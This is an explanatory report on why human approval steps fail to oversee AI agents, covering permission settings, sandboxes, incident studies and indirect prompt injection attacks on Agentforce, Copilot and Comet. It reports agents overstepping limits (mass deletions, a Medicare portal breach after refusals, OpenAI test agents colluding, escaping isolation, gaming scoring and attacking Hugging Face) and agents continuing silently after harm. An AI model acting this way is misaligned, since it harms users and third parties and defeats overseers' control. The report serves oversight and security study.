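# Human oversight of AI agents: why approval steps fail and what adequate supervision requires

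## How a person approves an agent's action, and what has to go right

Human oversight of AI agents means that a person can watch, correct or stop them. Here, an agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, in a loop, with little step-by-step instruction. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for someone to read, an agent can delete files, send email, pay for things or change a company's database. Many organisations therefore use approval requests, known in products as permission prompts, which stop the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. The reviewer is the person who answers the request or checks the agent's finished work.

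Developers rely on approval partly because no other safeguard prevents every mistake. A model can misread what its user meant. It can also fall for indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists its defences against such attacks (training, monitoring of live traffic, outside testers) and concedes that even together they are no guarantee. It calls the user's power to decide what Claude can and can't do the most direct way of staying in control. Some decisions also depend on preference, and a model can't learn from training whether a particular user still needs last year's drafts. The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea by requiring providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them.

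### From proposal to execution

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the software and standing instructions around it. Tools are the programs and services the model can use, such as a command line or a mailbox. The environment is the machine or account in which the agent runs, including any files it can reach. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes for developers how these parts work in a cycle, in which the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete.

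Suppose a researcher opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a project folder on her laptop and types "tidy up this folder". The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software, called the harness, to carry out one action. This call lists the files. The harness runs it and adds the listing to the text the model works from. After a few more calls to open some of the files, the model outputs a call to the command-line tool with a command to delete a subfolder, `old_exports`. Nothing on the disk has changed yet, because the model has only written the command and only the harness can run it.

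Before it does so, the harness puts the call through a fixed sequence, which Anthropic sets out in its developer documentation:

1. Hooks, small programs that a developer has added, run first and can refuse the call outright.
2. Deny rules come next. A match ends the matter, whatever the later settings.
3. Ask rules force an approval request.
4. The permission mode applies. This is a session-wide setting that approves some classes of action, nearly all of them, or none.
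5. Allow rules approve whatever they match. Calls that need no permission, such as reading a file in the project, also pass at this point.
6. Anything still undecided goes to the person, or to a function that the developer has written to answer in the person's place.

The researcher comes last in this sequence, and earlier steps can decide a call before it reaches her, unless an ask rule sends it to her directly. When a call reaches her, the approval step receives the tool's name and input and must return either allow or deny, according to Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*. Here the tool is the command-line tool, and the input is the text of the delete command. If she allows it, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. If she refuses, the command does not run, and the agent can propose something else.

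The surrounding software, not the model, enforces the permission rules, as Anthropic stresses. Instructions in the prompt only shape what the model attempts. If the researcher had typed "ask me before you delete anything", the model might or might not have complied. An ask rule that matched the delete command would have held the call for approval either way.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic classes such episodes as overeager behaviour, in which the agent works towards the user's goal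 but takes more initiative than the user would have approved.

### Allow rules, bypass mode and sandboxes

An agent that stops for approval at every step is slow to work with, so products let people set allow rules, which let a class of actions run without an approval request. A rule can be narrow (run this project's tests) or very broad, and its breadth is easy to misjudge. A rule that lets the agent run any Python script also lets it delete, overwrite or upload anything the user could, though it looks like permission for one program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) therefore treats such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

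Bypass mode is a setting that turns off approval requests, with a few exceptions in Claude Code. There, deny rules still block actions, ask rules still produce a request, and no mode automatically approves a recognised command to delete something like the user's entire home directory. Nearly everything else runs without a request. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and documents several settings between full manual approval and full bypass. In the researcher's folder, with no other rule in force, the same tool call has quite different results under these settings.

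| Setting in Claude Code | What happens to the call that deletes `old_exports` |
|---|---|
| Manual | The software shows the researcher an approval request |
| Accept edits | The deletion runs at once, because the folder lies inside the project |
| Auto | A second model reviews the command and allows or blocks it |
| Don't ask | The software refuses the call |
| Bypass permissions | The deletion runs at once |

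The second model in the "Auto" row is an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic announced Auto as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 2026, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions generally, beginning with a later version. Users who haven't changed their settings may therefore see few or no approval requests.

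A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries. Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which control whether the agent asks before an action, from sandboxes, which limit what the action can reach once it runs. A deny rule can protect a directory against the agent's own file tools and the shell commands that the software recognises, but a script that the agent runs can still write there if it opens files itself. For that case, Anthropic refers developers to a sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

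Sandboxes have their own drawbacks. Each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic notes, and any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Sandboxes also cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted actions inside the permitted area. The researcher's agent needs write access to the project folder to tidy it, and that folder contains `old_exports`. A sandbox would protect the rest of her laptop but not that subfolder.

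### Where a person can step in

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a highly capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. When the concern is a single harmful action, when the person can step in matters more than what the role is called. The person can step in before each action, before the whole plan is carried out, during the work, or after it.

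The process described so far has a person approve each action, but in practice the reviewer rarely sees every action. In the approver role that Feng and colleagues imagine, the user specifies in advance which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login, and the agent does the rest without asking. They list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. This is hard in the tidy-up, for example, because deleting a folder of old exports is routine unless the folder contains the only copy of something.

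Approving a plan lets the user decide before the agent starts making changes. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and the software normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. The user can rewrite the plan first. Anthropic introduced the mode because people tune out repeated requests, and it argues that users most want to exercise judgment over overall strategy. Consistent with that, it reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. The gap shows that people engage more with plans, but not that they catch more danger there, since a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, and most individual commands presumably deserve approval. The user also approves a plan before the agent has done the work that may reveal problems. For example, an approved plan can include "Remove outdated exports" before anyone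 has looked inside the folder. Accepting a plan can also loosen later oversight, because the Claude Code menu that Anthropic describes lets the user approve the plan and switch to auto mode in one choice.

In live watching, the agent runs until the person interrupts it. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the tool call in progress, whereas a typed correction takes effect only after the current calls have finished. Users seem to move towards live watching as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing usage research by Anthropic, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions over 40%, while interruptions rise from roughly 5% to 9% of turns. Resilient Cyber reads this as a deliberate change of strategy. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether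 people interrupted in time, and a delete command can finish before anybody has read it. Live watching also depends on the person's continued attention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of the twelve people who tried a web-browsing agent wanted to leave it running while they did something else.

The final check happens after the agent has finished its work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a developer who asks for a "like" button. The agent writes the code, runs the tests and hands back the result, which the developer then tries out. This is sensible as long as mistakes are reversible. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic points out that these copies cover only file changes, and that nothing comparable exists for actions on databases,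 online services or live deployments. A check after those actions can find damage but can't prevent it.

### Four conditions and their product

Suppose `old_exports` holds the only copy of last year's survey data. An approval request protects that data only if four things happen in order.

First, the software has to show the researcher an approval prompt. In accept-edits mode, or under an allow rule broad enough to cover the command, no prompt appears, so the researcher never learns that there was a decision to make.

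Second, the request has to show the facts that the decision depends on. The approval step receives a tool name and a command. The command includes the folder's name, which suggests that the contents are rubbish, but it doesn't mention the survey data or the missing backup. If the agent had put its deletions into a script, the command might have contained only the script's name.

Third, the researcher has to notice, which here means recognising the action as harmful and refusing it, not just having the words on her screen.

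Fourth, her decision has to apply to the action that actually runs. Refusing a delete command doesn't protect the data if the agent can then delete it through a script that an allow rule covers. And if she approves a script, she permits whatever the file contains when it runs, which may differ from what she read.

As a formula:

P(stopped) = P(asked) × P(shown, if asked) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(refusal takes effect, if noticed)

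Each factor counts only the cases that passed the one before it. Under the chain rule of probability, the four factors need not be independent, but they must all describe the same set of harmful actions. If someone measures how often reviewers notice harm in commands that look alarming at first glance, then applies that rate to inconspicuous ones like the deletion of `old_exports`, the answer will be too high. The formula also leaves out harm stopped by luck, as when a reviewer refuses a harmful command only because it looks unfamiliar.

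This example uses invented numbers to show how the four rates multiply. The software asks for approval before 75% of harmful actions. The request shows the decisive facts in 80% of those cases, the reviewer notices them in 30% of the cases where they appear, and 95% of refusals take effect.

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.171

The check stops about 17% of harmful actions. Out of 1,000, the software never requests approval for about 250, and for another 150 its request doesn't show what matters. The reviewer overlooks 420, and 9 go ahead despite a refusal, which leaves 171 stopped. Attention is the weakest link, but even if reviewers concentrated well enough to notice every harmful action that the request revealed, the check would stop only 57% (0.75 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.95). The other 43% would get through for reasons reviewers can't control. Fixing everything except attention would stop only 30%,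 the rate at which reviewers notice harmful actions they are shown. To stop 90% of harmful actions with four equally reliable links, each link would have to hold about 97.4% of the time.

The catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses, can make such a system look better than it is. In this example it is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. It ignores the quarter of harmful actions that never reached a reviewer, and it counts refusals even when they did not stop the action.

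The factors also affect each other. Suppose an organisation deletes all its allow rules, so every action needs approval and the first factor rises to 1. Reviewers face many more requests, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests repeat, lowers the noticing rate from 30% to 20%. The product is 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 15%, which is lower than before the change. These figures are invented, like the first set, but they show why asking more often is not automatically safer.

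Research on oversight in general has produced a similar list from a different starting point. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and technical research, starts from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It concludes that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Access to facts corresponds to the second condition above, and causal power to the fourth. Self-control and fitting intentions bear on the third, since a reviewer who wants to finish quickly has a reason not to look closely. The paper doesn't list the first condition separately, but it deserves its own entry for agents because they make so many decisions before any person hears of them.

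### Presence and effect

A reviewer who allows every request takes part in every step of an agent's work but changes nothing. The log shows a human decision beside each action, but the third factor is zero, so the product is zero. A useful evaluation compares the harm that happens with the reviewer in place to the harm that would happen without one. It also counts refusals of harmless actions, because a reviewer who refuses everything prevents all the work along with the harm.

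Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by disengaged approvers. They argue that if approval is a single easy click, an agent that needs a user's approval to earn money carries similar risks to one that can earn money entirely on its own, though a safety framework might class the second agent as more dangerous.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web-browsing agent that combines nearly every control described above. Users can edit the plan before it runs, take over the browser at any point, approve irreversible actions and check a summary at the end. The twelve participants worked for a large technology firm and were already familiar with agents. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong result. So did five of ten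 attempts at collecting a set of recipes, and one of nine at putting a pizza in a shopping cart. The researchers chose tasks that the agent sometimes gets wrong, so these are not everyday error rates, and the mistakes were far less serious than deleting a database. The participants had every opportunity to step in, but they did not know that something had gone wrong. The researchers conclude that the usual practice of describing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

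## Actions that no person is asked about

The people who tried Magentic-UI were watching the screen, but many agent actions are never put to a person for approval. A rule, an earlier click or a default setting may already allow them, or the agent may be running while its user is asleep. Even without an attacker, these gaps lower the first factor in the product, which is the share of harmful actions for which the software asks for approval.

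### How one rule can permit almost anything

An allow rule for shell commands, the typed commands that an agent gives to the computer, works by matching text. If a proposed command matches a pattern that the user has allowed, the harness runs it without requesting approval. The wording of a command is a fair guide to its result when the program does one job, such as listing the files in a folder. But an interpreter such as Python carries out whatever instructions it receives, usually from a separate file, so the wording of the command doesn't show what it will do. A rule that allows Python scripts therefore covers whatever anyone later puts in such a file, including instructions the agent has just written.

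Suppose the researcher with the `old_exports` folder asks for a chart on Monday. The agent writes a short Python script, and when the software prompts her for approval, she allows Python commands from then on. On Thursday the agent tidies the folder and uses a Python script to delete files. The command again begins with "python", so it runs without her approval. Even if she has a rule that requires approval for the ordinary delete command, it doesn't apply, because the agent didn't use that command. Even a rule that only lets the agent run the project's tests permits more than it appears to if the agent can edit the tests, because running them executes whatever code they contain.

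Most people create a rule like this by choosing a "don't ask again" option while doing something else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks the agent to replace one word in one file. Codex displays the command, and the user can approve it just once or also approve later uses of the same text-replacing command. The second option doesn't mention a file, so a user who chooses it for a one-word edit can also approve an unknown number of future edits to other files.

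Command filters are weak because they check the wording of a command and not its effect on the files, as Zhong and colleagues explain. An agent can delete a file with countless different commands, and one command can do different things depending on what follows it, so longer lists of patterns don't fix the problem. Anthropic's auto mode ignores interpreter rules for that reason, but it leaves them in the settings file, and Anthropic notes that they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. By then she may have forgotten making them.

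### How common these settings are

According to figures Anthropic published in August, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules, but it does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% of active users had a rule that permits nearly anything, which is almost everyone who had written one. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, the figure is about 24% of active users.

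Users also choose settings that let agents act without asking for approval. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

The 62% is weaker evidence of danger than the 25%, because it counts a person who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command the same as a person who never sees a request. The 25% counts sessions, so it better reflects everyday work, but it doesn't separate sessions in an isolated container, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode, from sessions on a laptop full of private files. All the figures come from Anthropic's own records and appeared in its case for replacing manual approval with auto mode. None of them measures how many harmful actions went ahead without a request. They do show that the 97% approval rate covers only the requests that remained after users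 had already allowed many actions to run without one.

Default settings also differ between products, as Zhong and colleagues found when they compared six widely used coding agents. In Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, the agent's own file tools could change any file in the project without approval. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required approval for such changes in the versions the researchers examined.

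### Delegated and unattended work

An agent can also pass part of its task to other agents. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to launch a small number of subagents and exchange information with them when they have a tool for it. A person who approves such a handover sees only an assignment, perhaps "find duplicates among the old exports". The second agent makes its tool calls later, under the rules that apply to it. If those rules are looser than the first agent's, the handover widens the permissions without anyone having decided to do so.

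Unattended runs are designed to proceed without a human reviewer. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving company, has agents work on research code overnight and return finished changes for review by morning. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the completed work. An overnight approval request would halt a run until someone woke up, so the arrangement only makes sense if requests are rare. Both companies use an automated reviewer while the agents work.

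An agent can also lose the instruction to ask during a long run. When a session grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness condenses the earlier part, and a sentence such as "check with me before deleting anything" can drop out. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent had lost an instruction this way, and 38 in which it ignored an instruction it still had. They point out that a better model alone can't prevent the loss, because the instruction is no longer in the text the model receives.

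### What 290 reports of file misuse contain

These figures come from the first systematic study of what coding agents do to their users' files. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attack methods and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated damage.

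To sort the reports by cause, the researchers first read 100 of them and defined categories by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest manually, and refined the definitions as they went.

Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 reports, a little over a third. In 80 of these the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the software had asked for approval without giving enough information; some reports fall into both groups. The model was a cause in 168 reports and the harness in 218. A single loss can easily involve all three, as when the agent picks the wrong folder, the filter doesn't recognise the command as a deletion, and the user has switched off approval requests. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted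 90% of the project.

A request would not necessarily have prevented all of the other 79 cases, since some of those users would presumably have allowed the action if asked. The study also can't measure how risky bypass mode is, because users don't file fault reports about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Comparing sessions with and without requests would require the number of each and the damage that occurred in them.

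In reports where the agent's reaction to an unreviewed mistake was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, while 10% noticed later and 8% were unaware of it until security researchers described the problem. The true share of late or missed discoveries is probably higher, because people who never notice a loss can't report it.

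### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how long discovery can take even when the company running the agents has its own security staff. In the better-known one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some safeguards and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. With tens of thousands of agents running, nobody could have approved each command.

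*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve, and they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

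| Date in 2026 | What the agents were doing | What people at OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training | An internal team observed instances of both |
| 26–27 June | Taking administrator control of an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking tests, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
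| 4–7 July | Overloading the same service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reaching the internet again and setting up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
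| 19 July | Breaking further into OpenAI's systems | A monitoring alert started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | Staff linked their agents to the break-in, stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days when an alert started the investigation. The agents had gone from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Somebody reading the logs once a day could have found the attack only after most of the damage was done.

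The failures recorded for May and June are harder to excuse. People at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, and had traced an alert to the right tests two weeks before the attack. But no one with the authority to end the run had put these observations together. OpenAI says that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In June, the tests kept running while the meaning of the alert was still unclear. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

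OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company made this judgment after it knew what to look for. The outside evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mostly on records from 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. Their work supports the number of agents and messages, but OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what, and when.

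### The Medicare portal

The search for similar cases found an earlier one from 18 June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had first refused some of the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). A refusal from somebody else's website is an obvious point for an agent to stop and consult a person. This agent consulted nobody, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion at the time.

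Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. Finding it took a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September, more than three months after it happened.

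The two long gaps have different causes. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first eight weeks, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for four weeks without disclosing it, a delay that better monitoring would not have shortened. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

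The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But the breach came to light late because nobody was looking, and more sensitive files on the same portal would have been just as exposed for just as long.

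Searching for incidents afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI said publicly that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and that it had by then notified more than 100 organisations. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and had told the government of New South Wales about a newer incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, though it is only one case, reported by the company itself.

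### When it is reasonable not to ask

There is a good argument for skipping approval requests in some settings. If an agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the files, and the user can undo anything it does there, stopping it before each command protects very little. The user's attention is better spent reviewing the finished changes once. Zhong and colleagues take this view and, to make it practical, built a file system that holds every change aside until the user accepts it and lets the agent inspect and undo the effects of individual commands.

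The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the agents mistook the changes for part of the task, but the changes were still pending and the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as in the ordinary set-up and interrupted the user less. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own system, but the results suggest that a person can skip most advance approvals and still make the final decision.

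The argument depends on the work being reversible, and often it isn't. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell from the reports whether users had recovered from the harm, 40% of the cases could not be fully repaired. In 42% of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project folder, so a saved copy of the project alone wouldn't have undone it. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone at all, and 17% of the cases involved leaked secrets. The researchers' file system therefore still pauses for approval before an agent reads sensitive files.

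The sandbox also has to be as closed as its owner believes. OpenAI's wasn't, partly because some of its tests needed to browse the web or install software, which required openings. Ordinary products often have weaker barriers. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, two ran shell commands in a sandbox by default, and both offered to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside. Three had a sandbox that the user had to switch on, and one had none. The researchers found that repeated offers to leave the sandbox push people to turn it off altogether.

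Finally, someone has to check the result while the old version still exists. The researcher could give the agent a copy of her project folder in a container with no network connection or stored passwords. The agent could then delete files without asking, and she would compare the tidied copy with the original before replacing anything. If the agent deleted `old_exports`, she would still have the survey data on her laptop, whereas with bypass mode on in the original folder, she would lose the only copy before she could check the result.

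## Instructions the agent reads and the person never sees

The gaps described so far can occur without an attacker, but an outsider can also exploit them through indirect prompt injection, by planting instructions in material that the agent reads. Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection* contrasts this with direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types a message designed to get round the model's rules. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim and often doesn't know it happened.

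### How outside text becomes an order

Suppose the researcher connects her agent to her mailbox and asks it to summarise the replies to a survey invitation. One reply from a stranger contains a paragraph telling the agent to send the list of participants to an outside address. She hasn't opened that reply, because she asked for the summary to avoid opening them all.

The harness fetches the replies and adds them to the model's input, which already contains the developer's instructions and the researcher's request. Akamai attributes the weakness to this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted material. Developers can label each part with its origin and train the model to use the labels, but training reduces, but does not eliminate, the chance that the model will obey the stranger. An ordinary mail program can display "delete all messages" without deleting anything, because it never treats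 the body of a message as a command. A language model has to interpret the words to summarise them, and the same process determines what it does next.

Users often want an agent to follow some of the instructions in outside material, so telling it to ignore them all wouldn't solve the problem. For example, someone may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on the maker's website. The agent has to work out which outside instructions its user would endorse, and an attacker can make a harmful one look like part of the task.

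If the model follows the instructions in the stranger's paragraph, it outputs a tool call to send the list. The harness can check that the agent is allowed to send email, but it can't determine from the call whether the request came from the researcher or the stranger. The researcher gave the agent access to her mailbox and files for other purposes, and the stranger now benefits from that access without knowing her password. The agent then finishes the summary she asked for.

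### Why the person notices nothing

An agent can read text on a web page that a person doesn't see. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. The attackers had put instructions outside the visible area of the page or in data intended for machines. One site imitated a software library's documentation and told any coding agent that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. A developer who opened the page would not have seen those instructions, though the site also tried to cheat human readers.

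Instructions can also be visible to people and still go unread. Companies give agents their incoming enquiries and support messages so that employees don't have to read each one. An employee could find an attacker's instructions by opening the right record, but has no reason to check that one.

Finally, the harmful step may not trigger an approval request. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes an attack that Zenity Labs demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Zenity Labs is the research team of a company that sells security for agents. In the demonstration, the user asked the agent to handle a calendar invitation that contained an attacker's instructions. The agent read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker without asking for approval. It still gave the user the expected response.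 Perplexity fixed the problem before Zenity published it.

Agents sometimes misreport their work with no attacker involved, but here the response the user received could be accurate and still leave out the theft. Any approval requests also come one at a time, so a person can miss a cumulative violation, which is a breach they can recognise only by considering earlier steps.

### Agentforce and its precursors

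Salesforce sells software for storing customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for agents that work on those records. Companies can publish a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead, where anyone interested in a product can leave their details, and the software turns each submission into a customer record. In September 2026, Zenity Labs published a set of weaknesses it named SalesBleed, which began with this form.

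Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack began when an outsider submitted an enquiry containing instructions. An agent later processed the new record routinely, followed the instructions and sent customer data out of the company. No employee had to click on or approve anything, and the attacker never logged in to the company's system. An employee who had asked the agent to handle new enquiries would have had no sign that one of them was different.

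Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. According to its report, an attacker could have requested any data that the agent's record-query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, adds that an attacker could also have used the agent to post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Employees would presumably be less suspicious of their own company's agent than of a stranger.

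Zenity told Salesforce about the weaknesses in June. On 18 August, five weeks before publication, Salesforce finished repairing a safeguard that is supposed to stop data from leaving through outbound links.

More than a year earlier, in June 2025, the research group Aim Labs had published EchoLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to Zenity, an outsider sent a crafted email that entered the text Copilot worked from and caused it to leak data. Aim Labs calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" weakness of its kind in an AI product, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Zenity's history of such attacks begins in June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to make Microsoft's Bing agent leak data.

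Agentforce had an earlier case, ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce, and that such weaknesses are endemic to agents that look up documents to answer questions. His group investigates these weaknesses, so he has some interest in the claim, but later reports about Agentforce support it. In April 2026, Capsule Security reported prompt injection through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and SalesBleed followed five months later.

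SecurityWeek reports that after ForcedLeak, Salesforce regained control of a trusted web domain it had let expire and introduced changes to keep agents from sending output to untrusted domains. SalesBleed got past a safeguard with the same purpose. Restricting where agents can send output is sensible because it can protect data even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. But it doesn't prevent harm inside the company, such as changes to a customer's record, and the agent remains just as likely to treat an enquiry as an instruction. Salesforce told SecurityWeek in 2025 that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

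### Demonstrations and real attacks

Security researchers discovered the weaknesses in the SalesBleed, ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and Comet cases. They showed what an attacker could do, but their findings are not evidence that criminals had done it. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, claims that attackers exploited "in practice" the weaknesses Capsule found. However, an AI model wrote the summary, which also describes the weaknesses as a researchers' discovery, and both vendors had released patches. The claim needs better support before anyone counts the incident as a real theft.

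In the two campaigns Zscaler described, by contrast, real attackers built the pages and pushed them up the search results so that agents would find them. Zscaler ran its own agent on the sites in a sandbox with 26 different models. With four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, the agent made the fraudulent payment. The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service, but no model did once Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

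Mascellino reports attempts and test results, but no confirmed victims. The public evidence therefore shows that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection, but that researchers have so far produced the most serious leaks from business software. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a company whose agent leaks a customer list while answering an enquiry correctly has little reason to investigate. SecurityWeek notes that ForcedLeak would have had a good chance of going undetected.

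### Whether people notice a compromised agent

An attentive user might still sense that something is wrong with the agent's work. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers built a simulated workplace with functioning agents, called HAT-Lab, and wrote nine scenarios for it. In one, the participant played a personnel manager choosing between job applicants, and a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's ranking. In another, the agent wrote a medical report from a questionnaire that an attacker had tampered with.

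Five of the nine attacks were indirect prompt injections. Three others corrupted what the agent had stored or remembered, and one altered a tool's description. Each participant completed three tasks in about 40 minutes, without knowing that the study was about security. The attacks were designed to be reliable, and in advance tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, they worked 98.9% of the time. The study therefore measures how well people notice a compromised agent, rather than how vulnerable current agents are to attack.

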